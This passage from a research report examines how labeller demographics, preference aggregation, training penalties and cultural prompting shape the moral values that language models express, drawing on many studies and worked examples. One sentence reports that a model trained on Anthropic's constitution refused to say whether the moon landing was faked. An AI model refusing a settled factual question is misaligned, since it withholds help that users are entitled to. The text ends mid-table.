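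A gap that large is unlikely to be chance. But guessing each labeller's choice from their nationality would be right only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing at random. Two labellers from different countries would disagree 52% of the time, and two from the same country about 48%. Nationality would account for 4% of the variation, similar to the combined share for country and region in the D3CODE data.

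Such a difference could still matter a lot in training, because training favours the answer that most labellers prefer. In the reward-model calculation at the start of this report, with $\beta = 0.1$ and even starting odds, a 60–40 split becomes odds of about 58 to one. A model trained on the first country's ratings would nearly always advise staying, while one trained on the second country's would nearly always encourage leaving. The make-up of a labelling pool may therefore matter even if group membership predicts individuals' answers poorly, but only training models on different groups' ratings can show whether it has such effects in practice.

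Research on American labellers confirms that demographic groups are a poor guide to individuals. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, trained models to predict how each of 5,002 people would rate the toxicity of online comments. Models that also learned from the labellers' gender, age, education or sexual orientation did no better than models trained with people randomly shuffled between groups.

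That left open whether combinations of characteristics would work better, such as being a young Black woman with a degree. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Demographics* with 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people. The ratings came from five datasets, one each on intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and safety. The safety dataset was the American part of DICES. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B to predict ratings from the text alone, from the text plus the labeller's age, gender, race and education, or from the text plus the labeller's ID number.

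When the model had been given other ratings by the same labellers, their demographics improved its predictions a little and their identification numbers improved them much more. When it had to predict the ratings of new labellers, demographics made almost no difference. The small improvement in the first test came mainly from labellers whose combination of characteristics nobody else shared. Their demographic profiles identified them individually, so the model was picking up one person's rating habits instead of learning anything about a group.

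Without such training, models given a labeller's demographic profile predict that person's ratings slightly better than models given no profile. In *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023) gave InstructGPT the real demographic profiles of labellers. Its accuracy in predicting their ratings rose from 43% to 44% on toxicity and from 34% to 37% on sentiment.

None of these three results directly concerns nationality. Both Orlikowski studies used only American labellers, and the characteristics tested were those that vary within a country. Even if age and education predict little about Americans' ratings, whether a labeller is Egyptian or Australian might predict a good deal. The D3CODE figures suggest that country is also a weak predictor of offensiveness ratings, but the prediction experiments lacked suitable data to test this.

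### Age, politics and ethnicity

Demographic differences also show up when people choose between whole chatbots. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports on HUMAINE, a study of 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant chose a topic, sent the same messages to two anonymous models and said which was better. The study covered 28 models and recruited a sample balanced by age, ethnicity and political affiliation.

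Model rankings varied most by age. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came second among Britons aged 18 to 34 but tenth among those aged 55 and over. A labelling pool balanced by nationality but made up mostly of young people could still favour a chatbot that older users like less.

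Few of the conversations would have brought out a political disagreement, so the small effect of politics doesn't mean that Democrats and Republicans want the same answer on abortion. About 72% of the conversations were requests for information and 11% were requests for personal advice, with health and sport the most common subjects. When Petrova and colleagues asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, participants called it a tie 65% of the time, compared with 10% when asked which was better overall. Either the models behaved alike or participants had nothing in the conversations to judge them on, and either way the ratings would teach a model little about values.

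### Who gets recruited in each country

Labellers in these studies are not typical of their countries. D3CODE recruited through an online survey panel and accepted only people who reported a high level of English. In sub-Saharan Africa, 320 of its 530 participants were aged 18 to 30 and only 53 were over 50. PRISM also required English, and its sample was disproportionately white, Western and educated. It recruited through Prolific, the platform whose staff ran HUMAINE. Outside the United States and Britain, most of Prolific's workers were in Europe and North America, so Kirk and colleagues set up 33 separate country studies to get a better balance.

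Like InstructGPT's Filipino and Bangladeshi labellers, the online workers recruited for these studies may hold moral views unlike those of most people in their countries. Online workers in different countries probably also resemble each other more than the general populations do, because they have similar educations, share a language and read much of the same material. If so, these studies understate how far the countries disagree. The D3CODE comments add to the problem because they are in English and often concern American disputes, so some participants were judging arguments in which they had no stake.

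Davani and colleagues used English in D3CODE to imitate how companies usually collect labels. The dataset is therefore a reasonable guide to what a company would gain by hiring labellers from 21 countries in the usual way, but a poor guide to what people in those countries think. A company could check its own labellers cheaply by asking them the World Values Survey question on abortion and comparing their answers with the national results.

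### Nationality compared with measured views

If nationality is only a rough guide to labellers' views, a developer might do better to measure those views and recruit by them. Earlier American evidence strongly supports this. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and then answer questions about their beliefs. The more strongly people endorsed racist beliefs, the less offensive they found anti-Black posts, with a correlation of −0.51. The difference between Black and white raters was much smaller, at 0.3 standard deviations, and the two groups did not differ significantly on whether the posts were racist. A second study, with 173 people and 571 posts, found the same link with racist beliefs, but it was weaker.

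These beliefs were about almost the same subject as the posts. General moral values have been much less useful. Davani and colleagues sorted the D3CODE participants into six groups with similar scores on the moral questionnaire, regardless of region, and checked whether members agreed more with each other than with outsiders. They did in six of the eight regions, but in only one of the six moral groups. That group was more cohesive than any region, but members of another agreed less with each other than with outsiders. On this evidence, sorting people by broad moral values is no more reliable than sorting them by region.

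Moral scores explain some of the difference between individuals. In the earlier analysis of the D3CODE ratings, people who scored one point above their country's average on care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. The estimated effect of a country's average care score was larger, at 0.27, but Davani and colleagues emphasise the individual differences because the country effect was not statistically significant. With only 21 countries, that estimate is bound to be imprecise, so the data don't rule out an effect of national values.

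People's past judgments usually predict their other judgments better than demographics do. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro read some of a person's ratings and describe the values behind them in plain language. Another model then used the description to predict that person's other ratings. The descriptions were more informative than demographics on four of the five datasets that recorded demographics, including DICES and PRISM, although the PRISM result is noisy. Part of this advantage arises because a description drawn from someone's ratings can reveal how strictly they rate as well as what they value.

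The exception was a survey of American political opinions, where demographics did better because they included political affiliation. Of the datasets, this one's subject matter is closest to contested moral questions. Parties give their supporters a shared position on many issues, and religious denominations may do the same on abortion and divorce. A labeller's religion could therefore predict their answers on those subjects better than nationality does, at least in countries with several large faiths.

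Nationality predicts views on abortion better for some pairs of countries than for others. If a pool were half Egyptian and half Australian, and its members answered as the national survey samples did, nationality would account for about a third of the variation in whether they call abortion "never justifiable". If Russians replaced the Egyptians, it would account for about 3%. Hiring in Egypt would probably add views that are rare in Australia, provided the recruits resemble other Egyptians. Recruits in Russia could hold almost any view, so a developer that wants labellers from both sides of the abortion question would need to ask them about abortion.

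## Trials of a broader pool of labellers, and why it changes less than expected

A developer who recruits people from both sides of the abortion question still has to choose the answers they rate, combine their ratings and train a model on the result. Trials of more diverse pools suggest that much of the disagreement between labellers disappears during these steps.

### Models tuned on different groups' ratings

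*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested directly whether different raters produce different models. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five chatbot answers to prompts about gender for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings. The answers came from a model without safety training. For some answers, the researchers told the model to respond as someone who believes in patriarchy, and for others to focus on equality. Raters therefore saw a wider range of positions than most preference data contain, which should have made differences between groups easier to detect.

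The researchers then used DPO to tune separate copies of seven small models on ratings from women or men, liberals or conservatives, and White or Black participants. GPT-4o-mini scored their answers. Models tuned on women's ratings wrote answers that were 3.4 points less toxic, on a scale of 0 to 100, than models tuned on men's. Tuning on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised the share of emotionally aware answers by 5.0 points, and tuning on White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by 4.7 points.

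So the raters made a small difference. It is less clear what the difference means, because the scores reflect GPT-4o-mini's standard of emotional awareness. Black participants had been more inclined than White participants to call the original answers emotionally aware. If the two groups understand the term differently, a model tuned on Black participants' ratings could suit Black users better and still get a lower score from GPT-4o-mini. Two human experts agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 85% of a sample of 50 answers, but having each group judge the model tuned on its own ratings would have been more informative.

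How the researchers used the ratings mattered more than which group gave them. The table shows how far toxicity fell, compared with the untuned models, for each way they prepared the same pool's toxicity ratings.

| Preparation of the ratings | Fall in toxicity (points) |
|---|---|
| Every rating kept, five-point scale | 24.2 |
| Every rating kept, reduced to agree or disagree | 19.8 |
| Ratings of each answer averaged | 22.9 |
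| Majority vote on each answer | 15.8 |
| One rating per answer, picked at random | 14.6 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 3.9 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, a gap of 8.4 points. That is more than twice the gap between models tuned on women's ratings and models tuned on men's. Each answer had about three ratings, so keeping them all also gave the models more examples to learn from. The extra examples can't be the whole explanation, because averaging worked nearly as well with only one label per answer, the same number as majority voting. The five-point scale reduced toxicity 22% more than the agree-or-disagree version, though that version also dropped all the neutral ratings.

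The trial provides little evidence about the effect of labellers' country. Ali and colleagues did not tune separate models on German and American ratings. After accounting for gender, age, politics and ethnicity, they found no significant difference between German and American ratings on any of the five qualities, so a model tuned on German ratings would have had little national difference to learn. Germany and the United States are both rich Western countries, and the prompts were all about gender, so a pool split between Egypt and Australia might give a different result. The models were also small, with between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters.

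### Answers that labellers never see

Labellers can't choose an answer that nobody offers them. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a study from Meta, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) measured how often this prevents people from expressing a preference. They surveyed 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, for things like travel recommendations or help with writing, and picked the best of four answers. The researchers had chosen three by hand. For most requests, two of those were at opposite ends of one of the Inglehart-Welzel dimensions and one was balanced. The fourth answer was a Llama model's default.

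In all five countries, people's preferences varied widely around a balanced average. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 leading models, which answered freely, and had GPT-4o place the answers on the same two dimensions. In English, nearly every model's average score fell on the secular-rational and self-expression sides.

These scores matched only 41% of human preferences, counting people who were at or above the lowest score that any model reached on each of the two dimensions. The other 59% preferred answers that were more traditional, more concerned with security, or both, than any model's typical answers. The models' lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

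This uniformity affects preference data because developers usually get candidate answers by sampling a model several times. When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers this way, the set included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time, and at least one answer expressing survival values 30% of the time. If a developer hired only labellers who prefer traditional answers, those labellers would have none to choose in 85% of cases, and their choices would reflect length, tone or accuracy instead.

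Offering more candidate answers is inefficient. If each answer has the same independent chance $q$ of being traditional, a set of four contains at least one with probability $1-(1-q)^4$. If that probability is 15%, $q$ is about 4%, and a labeller would have to read about 23 answers to have a 60% chance of finding a traditional one. Making the sampling more random did not reliably help, because it varied the wording more than the values.

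The researchers give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one about giving themselves time. If the model almost never writes the religious reply, the data will contain no comparison between the two, and a reward model can't learn that anyone prefers it.

PRISM's candidate answers came from 21 different models, but those models mostly gave answers with similar values. To test whether the data could still teach a model different values, Zhang and colleagues replaced the human choices with those of a GPT-4o judge that always picked the more traditional candidate. They repeated this for secular-rational, survival and self-expression values, so each set of choices simulated a pool of labellers who agreed completely about which values they wanted. They then trained two Llama models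 on the choices.

Even then, the trained models gave more traditional answers than the original models only about half the time, roughly what chance would produce. This held for supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO, and when the researchers put examples in the prompt. However strongly PRISM's diverse participants held traditional values, they could not have taught them to these models through such comparisons.

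To remedy this, the researchers asked one model to "generate four responses that represent diverse values" instead of sampling four answers separately. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer from 30% to 53%. In about 70% to 90% of comparisons, models fine-tuned on these sets gave answers closer to the chosen values than the original models did. One model prompted this way was more useful for this training than 21 models sampled in the ordinary way.

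The same GPT-4o judge chose the training answers and scored the trained models, so the experiment shows that varied candidates let a model learn a preference, but not that people would notice the change. And 40% of the sets still lacked a traditional answer. The instruction also leaves what counts as diverse up to the model. If its training data covers religious views of divorce mainly through outsiders' descriptions, it might write a religious answer that few believers would choose.

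Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, compared with 1% in PRISM. The dataset covers no country in Africa, the Middle East or East Asia, but it lets developers train models on real people's choices between answers that differ in values.

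### How a divided pool produces one answer

With varied candidates and a representative pool, the data would finally contain the disagreement. The standard training method would then remove most of it. In the example at the start of this report, a 70–30 split between answer A (abortion is for the woman to decide) and answer B (it is wrong except to save her life) gave a reward gap of $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. More generally, if a share $p$ of labellers prefers A and the model starts with odds $o$ in favour of A, then fully optimised training produces odds of

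$$o\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is again the penalty weight. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove an equivalent result and report that developers usually set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. Such settings raise the labellers' odds to the tenth power or higher.

The table shows what a model that starts with even odds would do after training with $\beta = 0.1$.

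| Labellers who prefer B | Reward gap in favour of A | Odds of A over B | How often the model gives B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 | 3.5 billion to 1 | Practically never |
| 30% | 0.85 | 4,800 to 1 | 0.02% |
| 40% | 0.41 | 58 to 1 | 1.7% |
| 45% | 0.20 | 7.4 to 1 | 12% |
| 55% | −0.20 | 1 to 7.4 | 88% |

A developer could triple the share of labellers who oppose abortion, from 10% to 30%, and users would see no difference. Raising it from 45% to 55% would almost reverse the model's answer. A more representative pool therefore affects the answer mainly when it changes which side has the majority. Either way, the model's answers do not reflect the split in the pool.

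The starting odds can also hide a change in the pool. The 2024 paper *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* calls it preference collapse when a model discards minority opinions altogether, and traces this to a starting model that is already heavily one-sided. Suppose the starting model gives answer A 99% of the time, and 70% of a new pool prefers B. The trained model would still give B only about 2% of the time with $\beta = 1$, but 98% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$. Some value of $\beta$ in between would reproduce the pool's 70%, but that value would differ for every question.

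Real training often falls well short of these theoretical figures. For example, PPO left a neutral model's position on abortion unchanged even though every comparison rewarded one side. Developers can also remove the disagreement between labellers before training starts. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that many prominent systems reduce labellers' choices to a majority vote, which turns a 70–30 split into 100–0.

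When there are three or more answers, the winning one may be nobody's favourite. Halpern and colleagues review work in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine conflicting preferences into one decision. One result is that the usual reward model, given unlimited data and flexibility, ranks answers by their Borda score, a measure from an eighteenth-century voting rule. Here, an answer's Borda score is the chance that a random labeller prefers it to a random alternative.

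Suppose labellers also see a neutral reply that sets out both views of abortion. In this invented pool, 45% rank "her choice" first, the neutral reply second and "wrong" last. Another 40% rank them in reverse, and the other 15% put the neutral reply first, then "her choice", then "wrong". When each reply is compared with one of the other two at random, labellers prefer the neutral reply 57.5% of the time, "her choice" 52.5% and "wrong" 40%. The neutral reply comes top although only 15% of labellers like it best. It would still come top, with the same score, if the 45% and 40% groups swapped sizes. Broadening the pool could therefore leave a chatbot as neutral as before, or make it more so, without bringing its answers closer to Egyptian views.

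Borda scores also depend on which other answers labellers see. If a model supplies several near-copies of one secular answer, they can change the other answers' scores even though no labeller has changed their mind. Procaccia and colleagues, whose work Halpern and colleagues describe, correct for this by giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others. Someone still has to decide how to measure resemblance, because two replies about divorce can share most of their words but give opposite advice on whether to leave a spouse.

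### Repairs that keep the disagreement

One proposal is to fit several reward models instead of one. *MaxMin-RLHF*, a 2024 paper, shows that a single reward model fitted to several groups learns their average, weighted by each group's size. Fitting a separate model to each group keeps their preferences apart. Developers can group labellers by demographics or by how they rate. Grouping by ratings may work better, since nationality is often a poor guide to individual ratings. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that needs no groups. It fits a small set of reward models whose combined choices reproduce the split of opinion among the labellers.

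To use several reward models in one chatbot, a developer could show users several answers, merge them into a statement most people accept, let users choose, or pick a reward model at random each time. Random choice would preserve the 70–30 split across all users, but an individual user might get an answer they disagree with, and someone who asked about abortion twice could get opposite answers.

Slocum and colleagues keep one reward model and change the penalty instead. The usual penalty does two things at once: it keeps the model close to its starting point and keeps its answers varied. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives each function its own weight, $\beta$ for closeness and $\alpha$ for variety. The odds of A over B become

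$$o^{\beta/\alpha}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

With even starting odds and $\alpha = 1$, the model gives A 70% of the time if 70% of labellers prefer A. The method also weakens the starting model's lean. In the example where the model starts at 99% for A and the pool prefers B by 70% to 30%, setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$ makes the model give B about 60% of the time, fairly close to the pool's split.

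The researchers trained a Mistral model on the HH-RLHF preference data and got more varied answers with less loss of quality than from making the sampling more random. But quality fell as they approached fully proportional settings, and intermediate settings gave the best results. They suggest that noise in the data may be one reason. Labellers disagree on 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, and much of that is probably error. Preserving every disagreement therefore preserves mistakes, but a majority vote removes the minority's moral views along with the mistakes. Ideally, a developer would treat a question about abortion differently from a request for a summary, but that requires knowing in advance which disagreements are real and which are errors.

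Other researchers replace the reward model with a different voting rule. Nash learning from human feedback trains a model so that no rival model's answers would beat its own in a majority of comparisons. This helps when majority preferences form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, because the model then mixes the three answers. But if one answer beats all the others, the unpenalised version of the method always gives that answer, so in the 70–30 example it would never give B, which is even more one-sided than the standard method.

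Nash learning does have a theoretical advantage, but in average satisfaction rather than representation. Labels record which answer people prefer but not how much they care, so any method can choose an answer that most people like slightly and the rest hate. Gölz and colleagues, as reported by Halpern and colleagues, proved that among methods that use one comparison per labeller, Nash learning has about the smallest worst-case loss from this problem. The standard method's worst-case loss is at least about twice as large.

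Collecting more comparisons from each labeller may help more than changing the rule. With only one comparison per person, a population indifferent between two answers looks the same as one divided evenly into two opposing camps, because both split 50–50. Under certain assumptions, two comparisons from each labeller are enough to tell these cases apart. This requires a record of which choices came from the same person, which many preference datasets lack. Community Alignment has such a record, and its typical participant completed 26 conversations.

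### Asking the public for principles

Companies have also tried consulting the public about the written rules. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in which Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 American adults how a chatbot should behave. The sample matched the US population on age, gender, income and region, though it left out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants proposed statements on Polis, an online discussion platform, and voted on each other's. After removing duplicates and unusable entries, the researchers had 275 statements and 38,252 votes.

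They sorted the participants into two groups by voting pattern and scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement. The cut-off was about 0.72. A statement that 86% of each group supported would score 0.74 and be included. One that 95% of one group and 70% of the other supported would score 0.67 and be excluded, despite a large majority in both.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence*, a 2026 paper, objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. That objection is less convincing because the scoring let either group block a statement. A rule designed to find consensus leaves out whatever people disagree about, which is a more serious problem for contested moral questions. Every participant also lived in the United States, so a view common in Egypt but rare among Americans had little chance of being included or of blocking a statement.

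The resulting constitution shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's but put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for disabled people. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, so any difference between the models should come from the principles. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less stereotyping on all nine social dimensions they tested, including disability, and performed about equally well in language and mathematics. It was also more likely to answer contentious questions that evidence can settle. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the landing was real, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution refused to answer.

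The public's principles made the model more reticent about political opinions. Its answers were 2 to 3 points less similar to those of every American political group, from very conservative to very liberal, so it did not move towards either side. The researchers think the similarity fell because the model more often declined to give an opinion.

A group made up only of Americans may not share the outlook that Claude's answers already show. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4's answers to World Values Survey questions with those of people around the world. Claude's answers correlated most strongly with those from Germany (0.86), while the United States came 14th (0.77). Pourdavood argues that a constitution written within the culture that dominates the training text may reinforce its biases. This is possible, but the study didn't include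 a version of Claude trained without a constitution, so it can't show how much the constitution contributed.

OpenAI consulted people in more countries, 19 in all, for *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people, a third of them in the United States, ranked four answers to each of several value-laden prompts. All could read English. Three of the four answers were written to cover different opinions on how best to respond, which at least partly addressed the problem of candidate answers being too similar.

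OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with these rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% measures agreement with one model's reading of the Model Spec, and OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected that reading. The figure doesn't show how often participants would have agreed with ChatGPT's actual answers.

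The project's direct result was a set of edits to the Model Spec. OpenAI's staff turned the disagreements into proposals, adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on principle or because they were not feasible. They did not check the final wording with participants. Any effect on the model depends on how OpenAI later trains it to follow the revised text, and the project did not measure that effect.

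Like the American project, this one looked for preferences that participants shared. OpenAI says the participants' disagreements revealed cultural divides "where no single default will satisfy everyone", and leaves these to future research. It suggests that later work could define several defaults, each reflecting a different set of values.

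## Attempts to fit answers to the user's society

A developer can also adapt a finished model to each society without changing the labellers. The simplest method is cultural prompting, telling a model to answer as a person from a named country or culture would. Other methods take more work and train the model further on survey answers, or on the preferences of people from one country. Researchers have tested all of these methods, mostly with questionnaires, and found that they make the model's answers fit the society better, but not fully.

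### Naming the country in the prompt

Tao and colleagues had found that GPT models answer like northern Europeans by default. They then asked the models the same ten questions with a prompt saying that the model was an average human being born and living in a particular country. Across 107 countries and territories, this reduced GPT-4o's average distance from the real national position on the cultural map from 2.42 units to 1.57. The distance fell slightly more for GPT-4 (2.69 to 1.65) and far less for the much older GPT-3 (2.39 to 2.11).

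The average hides very different results for individual countries, as these GPT-4o figures show.

| Country or territory | Distance by default | Distance when the prompt named it |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Luxembourg | 0.59 | 2.72 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |

GPT-4o's default answers were close to those of Finnish survey respondents, but the match got worse when researchers asked it to answer as a Finnish person. The model may exaggerate national stereotypes, though the distance between its answers and the survey data doesn't show which way the answers moved. The match for Taiwan was already poor and also got worse, so the problem isn't limited to countries that the model matched well by default. Depending on the model, cultural prompting either didn't improve the match or worsened it for 19% to 29% of countries. A developer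 could use cultural prompting only for the countries where it helps, but would have to check each country against survey data and repeat the check for every new model.

*LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) covered fewer countries but many more models and questions. It put 63 survey items to ten American, European and Chinese models in 11 languages, each matched with one country, and collected about 330,000 replies. Naming the country in the prompt brought the answers closer to that country's values than switching to the local language did, and doing both worked no better than naming the country in English. On individualism, one of Hofstede's dimensions, the models' scores correlated with the countries' actual scores at 0.36 when only the language changed and at 0.78 when an English prompt named the country. With every prompt, however, the answers stayed biased towards the values of the Netherlands,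 Germany, the United States and Japan.

That bias matters a great deal for contested moral questions. The next table shows how much the 11 countries' average answers differed, measured as their standard deviation divided by their mean.

| Is it justifiable? | People | Models, local language only | Models, country named in local language | Models, country named in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
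| Abortion | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Divorce | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.09 |

Naming the country in an English prompt more than doubled the variation on abortion but left it at less than half the human level. On divorce, the models' answers varied less with this prompt than when only the language changed. The measure somewhat overstates the gap between models and humans, because dividing by the mean makes variation look smaller in a model that rates everything as more justifiable. But even if the models' average rating of abortion were twice the human average, a variation of 0.18 would correspond to only 0.36 on the human scale.

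### Whether models know what people elsewhere think

Cultural prompting can only work if the model knows the society's views. The most prominent study of this had discouraging results. In *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026), Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues had GPT models estimate how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a moral foundations questionnaire. They compared the estimates with the answers of 90,802 people.

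The models overestimated the moral concerns of Americans, Canadians and Australians and underestimated those of Nigerians, Moroccans and Indonesians. They rated care too high and purity too low. Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* that the errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The errors persisted when the researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries in local languages and prompted the models in those languages. A second questionnaire, based on a different theory of morality and covering 63 countries, showed the same pattern.

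The main sample came from the internet, so it may over-represent educated and globally connected people. People in some countries may also choose high ratings more readily, whatever the statement. If so, a model that doesn't account for this will seem to underestimate their morality.

Other results look much better. *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) asked 20 models how acceptable various acts are in particular countries, and compared their answers with World Values Survey data for 55 countries and Pew data for 39. The prompt told the model to recall the country's norms, reason about them and then give a score from −1 to 1. On the World Values Survey items, Claude 3 Opus's scores correlated with the survey averages at 0.90 and GPT-4o's at 0.89.

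These correlations reveal less about national differences than they seem to, because they pool all the acts and countries. A model that rated terrorism as unacceptable and divorce as fairly acceptable in every country would achieve much of the same correlation. The errors on single topics are more informative. Among the best models, the average error was 0.32 for abortion, 0.31 for homosexuality and 0.22 for divorce, or about 1.4 points for the first two and 1 point for divorce on the survey's ten-point scale. A model with errors of this size can easily distinguish Sweden from Nigeria on abortion, but it could confuse countries whose averages are a point or two apart.

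The way researchers ask the question also affects the result. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from the same university, asked GPT-4o for a number without the reasoning steps and found a correlation of only 0.50 with the World Values Survey. The two studies also handled missing survey answers differently, so reasoning may not explain the whole improvement. Still, a model might well be able to describe Nigerian views more accurately than its quick replies suggest.

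The pessimistic and optimistic findings conflict less than they appear to, because the studies used different kinds of questions. Zewail and colleagues measured how strongly people endorse general moral statements, while *EvalMORAAL* mostly tested whether models can rank specific acts correctly. Both found that models do worse outside the West. In *EvalMORAAL*, the correlation averaged 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for others. The type of question may also explain why GPT-4o did so well on Jordan in Tao and colleagues' test, although models generally do badly on the Middle East. A rough idea of Jordanians as religious and conservative would help a lot with ten items that include God, abortion and homosexuality, but would help little in estimating how much Jordanians care about equality.

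A model that can accurately describe a society's views may still not reflect them in its answers. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) cites work by Meister and colleagues in which models could describe how a group's opinions were distributed but often failed to reproduce that distribution when they answered as members of the group.

### Training on survey answers

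Fine-tuning on survey data gives models the missing knowledge directly, but it has involved trade-offs from the start. Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, found that fine-tuning improved English-language models' estimates of moral norms across countries but made their estimates of English moral norms less accurate.

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, identified a more serious cost. They fine-tuned six small models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries, including Nigeria, Jordan, Russia and the United States. They then had each model answer 31 questions as particular people, described by country, region, sex, age, class, education and marital status. For a question with $k$ ordered options, the similarity of two answers $a$ and $b$ is

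$$1-\frac{|a-b|}{k-1},$$

so answers of 3 and 5 on a ten-point scale have a similarity of 0.78. For questions without an order, it is 1 if the answers are the same and 0 otherwise.

Fine-tuning brought the models' answers closer to those of the people they were imitating, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100. But it also reduced the differences between answers for different countries. On the researchers' measure of these differences, real people scored 37.9, and the models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before fine-tuning. Afterwards every model scored below 11, and one version of Google's Gemma scored 0.5. That model gave almost the same answers when imitating a Nigerian as when imitating an Australian, even though its alignment score had improved.

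This measure compares people in different countries, so it doesn't directly show a loss of variety within a single country. But other figures in the paper suggest such a loss. People's answers to a question covered 3.6 different options on average, while the fine-tuned models' answers covered little more than one. The models also chose the most common human answer more often than people did.

The alignment score rewards this behaviour. Suppose 60% of a country's people accept divorce and 40% reject it. A model that always accepts divorce matches a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. A model that accepts it 60% of the time and rejects it 40% of the time matches only $0.6^2+0.4^2$, or 52%. On a ten-point scale, the safest single answer is the median, and the fine-tuned models did tend to choose middle options. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the deeper cause is that training favours simple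 internal representations, which can't hold many distinct cultures. Even if they are wrong, the scoring problem would remain, and a developer who looked only at the alignment score would mistake the flattened model for an improvement.

### Models trained on local text

Some countries have chosen to build their own models. Tao and colleagues mention a Swedish version of GPT and a Japanese government project to develop an equivalent of ChatGPT, both meant to reduce cultural and linguistic bias. Few studies have tested whether such models give different moral answers, and the results so far are discouraging. The Arabic model Jais and the Russian model YaLM gave answers closest to those of Germany and the United States.

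Czolgowski and Iyasele tested the Polish model Bielik alongside an American Gemma and a Chinese Qwen. Each model answered World Values Survey questions as 63 types of people from three countries, defined by sex, age and education. No model did best on its home country, and Qwen's match with Chinese respondents was the worst of any model with any country. Qwen's smaller size, 4 billion parameters against 11 and 12 billion for the others, might partly explain this. The test measured how well the models imitate people described in a prompt, averaged over many questions, so it doesn't show how Bielik would answer a Polish user who simply asked about abortion.

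The researchers then fine-tuned each model on the five types of people it matched worst. This took fewer than 1,200 training examples and less than 15 minutes on a single graphics processor. Bielik's mismatch fell by 16.8%, and its match with all five groups improved. But the groups it matched worst were older Americans before the correction and older Chinese people after it. This is a reason to check a model's fit with other societies after correcting it for one.

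### Reward models for one country

Developers can train on people's ratings of AI answers instead of survey answers. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) starts from a general reward model and trains separate versions on PRISM ratings from people in Australia, Canada, Chile, Israel, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa. A developer could use the Chilean version, for example, to train an assistant for Chile.

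Their method first discards comparisons on which the country's raters agree with the general model, since these teach nothing specific to the country. It then gives the remaining comparisons less weight the more strongly the general model disagrees with the raters. If the general model gives the raters' choice a score of $r_+$ and the answer they rejected $r_-$, the weight is

$$\min\left(1,\;e^{(r_+-r_-)/T}\right),$$

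where $T$ controls how quickly the weight falls. With $T=1$, a comparison in which the rejected answer is two points ahead counts for only 0.14 of a full comparison.

The table shows how often one family of these reward models predicted raters' choices, averaged over the seven countries. The last column covers only comparisons where the country's raters differed from the general model.

| Training | All comparisons | Country-specific comparisons |
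|---|---|---|
| None (the general model) | 58.6% | not reported |
| All the country's ratings | 62.1% | 27.4% |
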